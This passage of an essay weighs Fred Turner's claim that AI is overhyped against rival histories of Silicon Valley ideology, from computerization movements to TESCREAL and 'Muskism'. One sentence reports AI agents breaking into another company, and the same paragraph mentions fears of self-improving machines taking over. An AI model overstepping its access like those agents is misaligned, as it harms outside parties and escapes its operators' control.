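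Turner never said how much more effective AI would have to become, but a rise from one hour to 27 is "a lot" in any ordinary sense, and AI has met his condition for software and mathematics at least. The "middle mind", the comparison with search and the 70% figure all described the models he knew in 2025. They can no longer support a general claim that AI is unimportant.

### Concerns that do not require weak AI

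Some of what Turner said about AI becomes more pressing as the models improve. He worries most about his students' writing. They learn to think by writing and rewriting in his courses, and he thinks his attention to their words is the most valuable thing he gives them. He said a student who lets a model do this work will be "de-skilled" and will suffer for it later. Sun agreed. She said engineers often know what they are trying to build because they have a specification, but she regularly discovers halfway through an essay that her thesis is wrong, and a model would have bent the facts to fit her original thesis.

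Turner also complains that models make his prose sound like an eighth grader's, with three clauses in every sentence. He hopes students will notice the difference in quality and prefer to do the work themselves. But if models come to write well, students will lose one reason to practise, and the loss of skill that Turner fears will become more likely.

Turner's concern about AI in war is speed. His former student Daniel Akselrad studied digital interfaces on the battlefield and found that they sped up decisions so much that a soldier could fire before fully thinking about whether to. These systems did not use AI, but an AI system that identifies targets faster could leave even less time for thought. Turner also fears that generals, who compete for status by controlling weapons, will feel they have to use the ones they have. He raised these concerns after Sun objected that talk of extinction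 lets people override every other concern. He did not respond to her point about extinction, so the interview doesn't show what he thinks about that risk.

Turner has taken part in Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI for some time, and he describes his mission there as expanding the definition of "human" beyond "user". He says people in technology talk about humans constantly but almost always mean users, and that many have not thought hard about what it meant to be human in earlier centuries. The distinction matters because AI also affects people who never use it. For example, when an employer's software rejects a job applicant, the employer is the user, and a software company that studies only its users will not hear from the applicant.

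Turner is much less concerned about people who spend a lot of time talking to chatbots. He told Sun that they could talk to a search engine or to their dolls, and that he was "just not very worried about it". This is surprising from someone who objects so strongly to what dating apps do to intimacy. His view also assumes that chatbots are poor company. Unlike a doll, a chatbot answers, and the better it answers, the more easily someone might prefer it to other people. When Julius Freeman, one of CAPTivated's hosts, said that people were treating AI as a therapist and friend and drawing away from one another, Turner did not repeat his reassurance but replied that slaveholders had also tried to break people's ties to the rest of their world, though his modern example was Facebook rather than chatbots.

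### Computerization movements

Turner's remaining argument is that AI gets too much attention, and he explains why with an idea from the 1990s. Rob Kling, a scholar of technology, and his colleague Suzanne Iacono argued that a new computing technology spreads partly through a social movement, which they called a computerization movement. *Revising the Conceptualization of Computerization Movements* (Hara and Rosenbaum, 2007) quotes their definition, in which advocates treat computer systems as "instruments to bring about a new social order".

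Like other social movements, a computerization movement has organizations that raise money, recruit members and supply respected leaders. Its members share a "frame", meaning an account of which problems the technology addresses and what would count as solving them. Vendors, journalists and researchers all help to spread it. Kling and Iacono found five beliefs at the core of these movements:

- Computing is central to a better world.
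- Improved computing can make the world better still.
- More computing is better than less, with no limit to where it belongs.
- Nobody loses from computerization.
- The main obstacle is people who refuse to cooperate.

Artificial intelligence was already one of their five leading examples, along with office automation and personal computing.

Turner told Sun a story that illustrates the last belief. At an event at Stanford, a famous political scientist who had served in government said of Europe, "They regulate," and one of the most eminent people in AI added, "We innovate." Turner called this "ideology in action." He said regulation is a social innovation that protects the parts of life AI does not address.

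The fourth belief, that nobody loses, fits today's AI companies poorly. Barrett points out that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both stress that their technology poses an existential threat, and people who say this cannot also believe the fourth claim. Turner's version of the concept allows for such warnings. He told Sun that people in a computerization movement may criticize the technology instead of promoting it, but they assert its importance either way. Someone who warns that AI will destroy humanity agrees with its promoters about how powerful it is.

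Kling and Iacono's original scheme differs somewhat. In Hara and Rosenbaum's summary, organized critics form a "countermovement" against the advocates. But Hara and Rosenbaum also thought the scheme put too much weight on utopian beliefs, and they wanted it to cover technologies with a bad public reputation. Kling himself had treated praise and alarm together. In *Reading "All About" Computerization* (1990), he sorted writing about computerization into five genres, starting with the utopian and the anti-utopian, and examined the unstated social assumptions in each.

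Turner's extension is therefore reasonable, but it makes his argument difficult to test. If praise and criticism both count as inflating AI's importance, no amount of public concern could show that importance is deserved. The concept explains how people come to treat a technology as important, but whether they are right depends on what the technology does. *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*, an article in the journal AI & Society that applies the concept to the current push for AI, finds that shared beliefs and ideals have been as influential as technical innovations, and that the innovations remain central.

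### Who puts AI at the centre of debate

Turner told Sun that corporate leaders in AI and related industries were moving AI to the centre of politics to gain power, although he allowed that they might fully believe what they said. He said shoe manufacturers were "screaming about tariffs and labor in China" instead.

Sun suggested that AI companies also hoped to use China to escape regulation. Americans disliked AI, she said, so the companies needed politicians to believe that the United States would lose to an authoritarian rival if it slowed down. Turner thought that makers of new technologies typically tie them to a story that already matters to the institutions whose help they need. Defending America against communism is one of the oldest such stories. He imagined a "Senator Smith" who knows nothing about language models but hears that they will help against communism and gladly provides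 the money. This explains why the argument persuades senators, but it would persuade them just as well if the competition with China were real and important. Turner would need other evidence to show that the competition is exaggerated.

He also blames the press. He said on CAPTivated that technology companies supply the news and that a story about a "giant superhuman being" attracts a larger audience than careful criticism. He and the photographer Mary Beth Meehan at first could not find an American publisher for *Seeing Silicon Valley*, their book of portraits of the area's working-class residents. Publishers asked where Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk were. After a French edition appeared, an American publisher took the book without paying an advance, and it quickly sold out.

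By the autumn of 2026, however, much of the pressure to discuss AI was coming from outside the industry. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. AP-NORC titled its October poll *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. A company seems unlikely to stir up this kind of attention to make money.

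Barrett describes a meeting in suburban New Jersey where his neighbours asked their congresswoman about data centres that use too many resources and about "recursively self-improving" machines taking over the world. He shares much of Turner's suspicion. He thinks executives use apocalyptic talk as misdirection, presenting themselves as witnesses to a danger that somebody else should prevent. The neighbours must have picked up the phrase "recursively self-improving", directly or not, from people who work on AI. But they had also been reading about the agents that broke into another company in July, and about criminals and state-sponsored groups using Anthropic's models to design bombs and pathogens. People would have had reason to discuss those events even if no executive had ever promoted AI.

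Turner's account of the companies' motives holds however capable AI becomes, since a firm can profit from attention to a powerful product as easily as from attention to a weak one. His ranking of problems is easier to dispute. He told Sun that AI was drawing good people away from more pressing matters, including the future of democracy, military policy and the distribution of resources. But working on AI draws people away from those matters only if AI has little effect on them. Freeman told him on CAPTivated that Amazon and Walmart were already replacing workers with AI. If that continues, anyone discussing the distribution of resources will have to discuss AI too.

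## Rival accounts of where AI ideology comes from

Other writers agree with Turner that today's AI leaders inherited much of what they believe, but they disagree about whom they inherited it from.

### Left and right in the Californian Ideology

Barbrook and Cameron wrote "The Californian Ideology" in 1995, tired of English people who would never privatize the health service but repeated *Wired*'s free-market ideas about the internet. The essay, reprinted in their book *The Internet Revolution* (2015), traces those ideas to the working lives of the people who held them. Programmers and designers earned good money and set their own pace, but they worked on fixed-term contracts with no guarantee of more work. They resented authority, as the New Left had, but could not question the market they depended on, which suited the New Right. Hostility to the state let them hold both attitudes. But to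 maintain that hostility, they had to forget that the American government had paid for nearly all of the internet's first twenty years.

Turner disagrees with Barbrook and Cameron about the counterculture. They treated hippies and the New Left as one movement that gave up politics after its defeat, whereas Turner's New Communalists had turned away from politics from the start. Barbrook has since come to agree. He told Schneider (2023), in *Polemic Becomes Canon*, that *Wired*'s editors came from a group that was "never on the left".

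Barbrook and Turner still differ about causes, with Barbrook treating ideology as a by-product of economic conditions and Turner arguing that somebody had to give computers their utopian meaning. Barbrook has some evidence from his classroom, where students learned the critique and then left for dot-com salaries. He also thinks the ideology is reappearing in AI, among a familiar mixture of hippie anarchists and would-be entrepreneurs. But he excludes self-driving cars because, he says, only a big corporation has the computing power to build them. The same is true of the most capable AI models, so by his test they may not belong to the Californian Ideology either.

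Becca Lewis, who earned her doctorate in Turner's department at Stanford and now teaches at MIT, argues that the right brought its own ideas to Silicon Valley. She focuses mainly on George Gilder, an anti-feminist writer in the 1970s, an advocate of tax cuts in the 1980s and one of the internet's most influential promoters in the 1990s. She told the podcast Speaking Out of Place that his views on gender ran through all three careers. Gilder thought feminism and welfare had made the male breadwinner obsolete, and he came to believe that the entrepreneur restored that role.

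In the 1990s Gilder and Gingrich's allies worked with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a group with countercultural roots, to keep the government out of the internet. Lewis told Tech Won't Save Us that the foundation's members expected hierarchies to dissolve online, while Gilder's circle wanted "natural hierarchies" to emerge once the state stopped interfering. Turner thinks Gingrich was drawn to something the New Communalists already offered, whereas Lewis says he and Gilder arrived with a complete programme and found the former hippies useful. She discussed her 2025 Guardian essay on the Valley's right-wing roots on This Is Hell!'s *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, and said that some of the Valley's ideologies had explicitly rejected feminism and racial equality.

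Jonathan Weber, who edited a San Francisco magazine about the internet business during the dot-com boom, remembers the period differently. Weber (2026), in *‘Change the World’ idealism is dying in Silicon Valley*, describes an industry that was equal parts liberal and libertarian until the 2010s and the pandemic divided it. He recalls the young Marc Andreessen as a cheerful idealist with liberal politics. Lewis points out that Andreessen was working quite closely with Gilder by the late 1990s. Both accounts could be right, because people can campaign together against regulation and agree on little else. Lewis makes a good case that an organized right was there and got much of the legislation it wanted, but she would need more ties like Andreessen's to show that it is the main source of what AI leaders believe now.

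### Ambitions older than the counterculture

These accounts are mostly about the internet, but AI is older than both the public internet and the communes. In his history dissertation at the University of California, *Artificial Intelligence*, Daniel Kelly studied three of the field's founders: Herbert Simon, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky. He found that all three were committed to "maximalist claims" about how technological change would affect society. They believed the public misunderstood their work and responded by speculating publicly about economics, the environment and the future of medicine. In 1965, for example, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do.

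The founders of AI reached these conclusions without the counterculture, which is a problem for anyone who traces AI ideology to the *Whole Earth Catalog*. Kelly argues that AI began as a tool of the centralized planning that the counterculture hated, then outlived the state projects it was meant to serve and helped to discredit them. This fits Turner's point that the Cold War laboratories came first. But it makes the communes a minor part of the history of AI, although they are central to Turner's history of the internet. It also weakens his suggestion that companies exaggerate AI to gain power, because professors were making the largest claims when they had almost nothing to sell.

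Jill Lepore, a historian at Harvard, connects the beliefs of today's technology leaders to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, whose members wanted engineers to govern in place of politicians, and to science fiction and comic books. *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)* (Hedges, 2026) introduces her book of the same name, which makes this connection. By the "Artificial State" she means government by corporate-owned machines without the consent of the governed. She told Kane, in *Jill Lepore on why Silicon Valley gets science fiction wrong*, that she does not object to computers in public offices. American officials have used tabulating machines for the census since the late nineteenth century. In her view, the danger began with the libertarianism that came out of Silicon Valley around the turn of this century, and she cites the 1996 "Declaration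 of the Independence of Cyberspace" by John Perry Barlow. Barlow was a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a regular on the WELL, so her history overlaps with Turner's here.

Lepore has to explain how Barlow's wish for nobody to be in charge turned into the technocrat's wish for experts to be in charge. One explanation comes from the communes Turner studied, where charismatic men took over once the members did without rules.

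Lepore also thinks technology leaders misread science fiction. Her favourite example of a warning is E. M. Forster's 1909 story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in cells and a machine provides everything until it breaks down and they die. Boucher and McAvan (2026) report a widespread view that billionaires have mistaken such dystopias for utopias. But not every enthusiast has misread the genre, since reading some science fiction correctly could also make someone a technological optimist. *We need to escape the Gernsback Continuum* quotes the novelist J. G. Ballard, who found in American science fiction from 1930 to 1960 a "certainty that science and technology can solve all problems".

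In "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the values behind artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Adherents of the first four hope in various ways that technology will transform or replace the human species. Rationalists try to improve human reasoning, effective altruists to do as much good as possible, and longtermists to protect the people of the far future. Some of the links are personal. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Half a century later, the founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met their early investor Peter Thiel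 through a conference on the singularity, the moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow.

Gebru and Torres argue that eugenicists' attitudes to race, class and disability survive in the movement to build AGI. They criticize people for ranking human beings, whereas Turner criticizes people for abandoning politics. Personal links show that AGI's early backers moved among transhumanists, but are weaker evidence that those backers inherited the eugenicists' prejudices. The people Gebru and Torres group together also want very different things. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025) recounts that effective altruists began with measures such as mosquito nets for distant strangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known Rationalist, now wants to halt the research that others in the group are racing to complete.

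### The state as a customer

Quinn Slobodian, a historian at Boston University, and the writer Ben Tarnoff disagree with the usual view of technology billionaires as libertarians trying to escape the state. Their 2026 book *Muskism* is named after Elon Musk, who in their view wants the state to depend on him. On Capitalisn't's *How 'Muskism' Is Changing American Capitalism*, Slobodian called the arrangement symbiosis, because both sides benefit. SpaceX has cut the cost of putting mass into orbit by over 90%, and governments that buy its launches and communications gain a capacity they did not have, but they also become reliant on a private supplier. Slobodian thinks AI makes the idea of escape even less plausible, because data centres on the necessary scale require enormous credit and the cooperation of public authorities, and nobody can build them from a private island in the Caribbean.

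Turner describes executives who find politics slow and want it out of their way, while Slobodian describes executives who need a strong state and only want voters to have less say in what it does. Musk fits Slobodian's argument unusually well because governments are natural customers for rockets, whereas a company that sells chatbot subscriptions to the public depends less on governments. But Slobodian is close to Turner on how tech executives picture society. He says that Musk, Andreessen and Altman start with an online network in which people are nodes that send and receive signals, and then ask what kind of society would serve it. Wiener had described society in similar terms, but he was worried about authoritarian rule.

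### Does Brand's line reach AI?

Turner based his 2006 argument on ties that a historian can check, such as whose letters Brand printed and who came to his conferences. By that standard, a resemblance between two sets of ideas is only a reason to look for such ties. Slobodian finds Musk's outlook "uncannily similar" to that of his grandfather, who led the technocracy movement in Canada. But the grandfather died when Musk was about four, and Slobodian doubts that Musk's mother passed the ideas on, so he calls the resemblance an "elective affinity" and does not claim that Musk inherited the ideas.

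Brand did visit Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which McCarthy directed, and in December 1972 *Rolling Stone* published his report on the programmers there. They were playing Spacewar, a game in which two spaceships duel on a screen. Brand wrote that computers were coming to the people and called this possibly the best news since psychedelics. His report gave the laboratory a glamour that few computer rooms had at the time. But he was excited about ordinary people getting to use computers, and hardly at all about the prospect of a machine that could think for itself.

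Brand was closer in outlook to Douglas Engelbart, who ran another laboratory a few miles away. In 1968 Brand helped with the cameras when Engelbart demonstrated the mouse and on-screen documents that two people could edit together. The journalist John Markoff, who has written a history of the counterculture and the personal computer, contrasts Engelbart's programme with McCarthy's. McCarthy wanted to build a machine that could do what a human mind does, while Engelbart wanted to "augment" people so they could solve harder problems themselves. The *Whole Earth Catalog*, which promised tools for individuals, fits Engelbart's programme, so if AGI is the completion of McCarthy's, the counterculture supported the rival programme.

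The contrast between augmenting people and replacing them is less clear now than it was in 1968, because one program can do both. A language model can augment a writer who asks it for criticism or replace one whose employer uses it instead. Still, a company that aims at AGI is aiming at replacement, however its customers use the product in the meantime.

People who see the counterculture in today's AI companies sometimes cite Dario Amodei's 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". The title comes from a 1967 poem by the San Francisco writer Richard Brautigan, who imagined people freed from labour and returned to nature under the care of benevolent computers. But the phrase had been in wide circulation for years. Markoff used it as the title of a 2015 book about robots, and the filmmaker Adam Curtis used the poem's full title for a documentary that attacked the idea. Amodei's essay is mostly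 about curing disease, economic growth and the survival of democracy. He expects the work to come from a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is very far from the small-scale technology the counterculture favoured. Near the end he uses a novel by Iain M. Banks as a model of the good society, which supports Lepore's emphasis on science fiction more than Turner's on the communes.

A better link is the *Whole Earth Review*, the successor to Brand's catalog. Its winter 1993 issue printed an essay by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicting that machines of greater than human intelligence would soon bring about a singularity. Farrell says this idea inspired the longtermists and Rationalists, and that people who shared their beliefs founded OpenAI. This is the sort of tie Turner looks for, because a countercultural publication carried a central belief about AGI to new readers.

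The idea also spread outside the *Whole Earth Review*. Vinge had first presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium, and the statistician I. J. Good had described a runaway "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Yudkowsky has written that he discovered the idea in a collection of Vinge's fiction. Brand's circle therefore helped spread a belief that would probably have reached the founders of AI companies anyway. The case for applying Turner's account to AI would be much stronger if one of those founders had learned the idea from the *Whole Earth Review*.

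### Origins and truth

Even if historians settled the whole genealogy of AI ideology, they would still not know whether AGI is possible or whether anyone should build it. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a belief true or false by where it came from. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said that he found the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. A daydream is no evidence about molecules, but chemists confirmed the ring by experiment.

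Farrell compares AI's prophets to the alchemists who promised gold and eternal life to the emperor Rudolf II. Whatever their motives, the alchemists failed to make gold because chemical reactions cannot turn one element into another, though physicists have since made small amounts from other elements. Farrell's case does not rest on this comparison. Reviewing Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, he agrees with Becker that the grand visions are "not inherently stupid". He recalls the sociologist Max Weber's argument that Calvinists' fear of damnation drove them to work and save, which supplied capital for the modern economy. Strange beliefs about AI may have led to useful machines in the same way. In June 2025 Farrell also doubted that current methods would soon lead to self-improving AGI. Unlike the history of alchemy, new results in mathematics and software bear directly on that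 claim.

The origins of a belief matter when people have no other reason to hold it. Someone who expects AGI within five years only because their colleagues do should want to know how those colleagues came to expect it. If they all got the idea from the same novel, their agreement is weak evidence. The expectation may still be correct, but that person needs another reason to hold it.

The charge of committing the fallacy is weaker against Gebru and Torres because they are discussing values, and no experiment can show whether a post-human future would be good. Even so, an idea's origins do not settle whether it is good. Several early campaigners for birth control were eugenicists, but few people today reject contraception for that reason. A critic has to show that the old ranking of human beings still affects what AI companies build.

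A history can show who benefits when people hold a belief. Barbrook told Schneider that the Californian Ideology was meant to get technicians and designers, a group between small business owners and well-paid employees, to support large corporations. He said it was never meant for the general population. Lewis notes that telecommunications companies funded some of the think tanks that called for deregulation in the 1990s. Farrell suspects that founders find it hard to understand criticism when their next round of funding depends on not understanding it. He thinks ordinary engineers have fewer such temptations. These incentives are a good reason to seek evidence from people who are not raising money, though they don't make the beliefs false.

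Such evidence can be hard to get. Farrell points out that AI companies have a near monopoly on data about what the newest systems can do. He also cites research suggesting that Google DeepMind's papers receive more citations than those of the four most influential universities combined. The people with the most at stake therefore strongly influence which questions researchers study.

A history can also recover forgotten choices. Barbrook and Cameron's example was Minitel, an online network that the French state telephone company launched in the early 1980s. The company gave away the terminals, and millions of people used them to book tickets, flirt and organize politically, years before most households anywhere had the internet. According to Lewis, one draft of the American telecommunications law of the 1990s would have set aside about 20% of the network for non-commercial public discussion.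 Supporters called it a public lane on the information superhighway. Lewis says her research overturned several of her assumptions, including that businesses would own the places where people argue about politics online.
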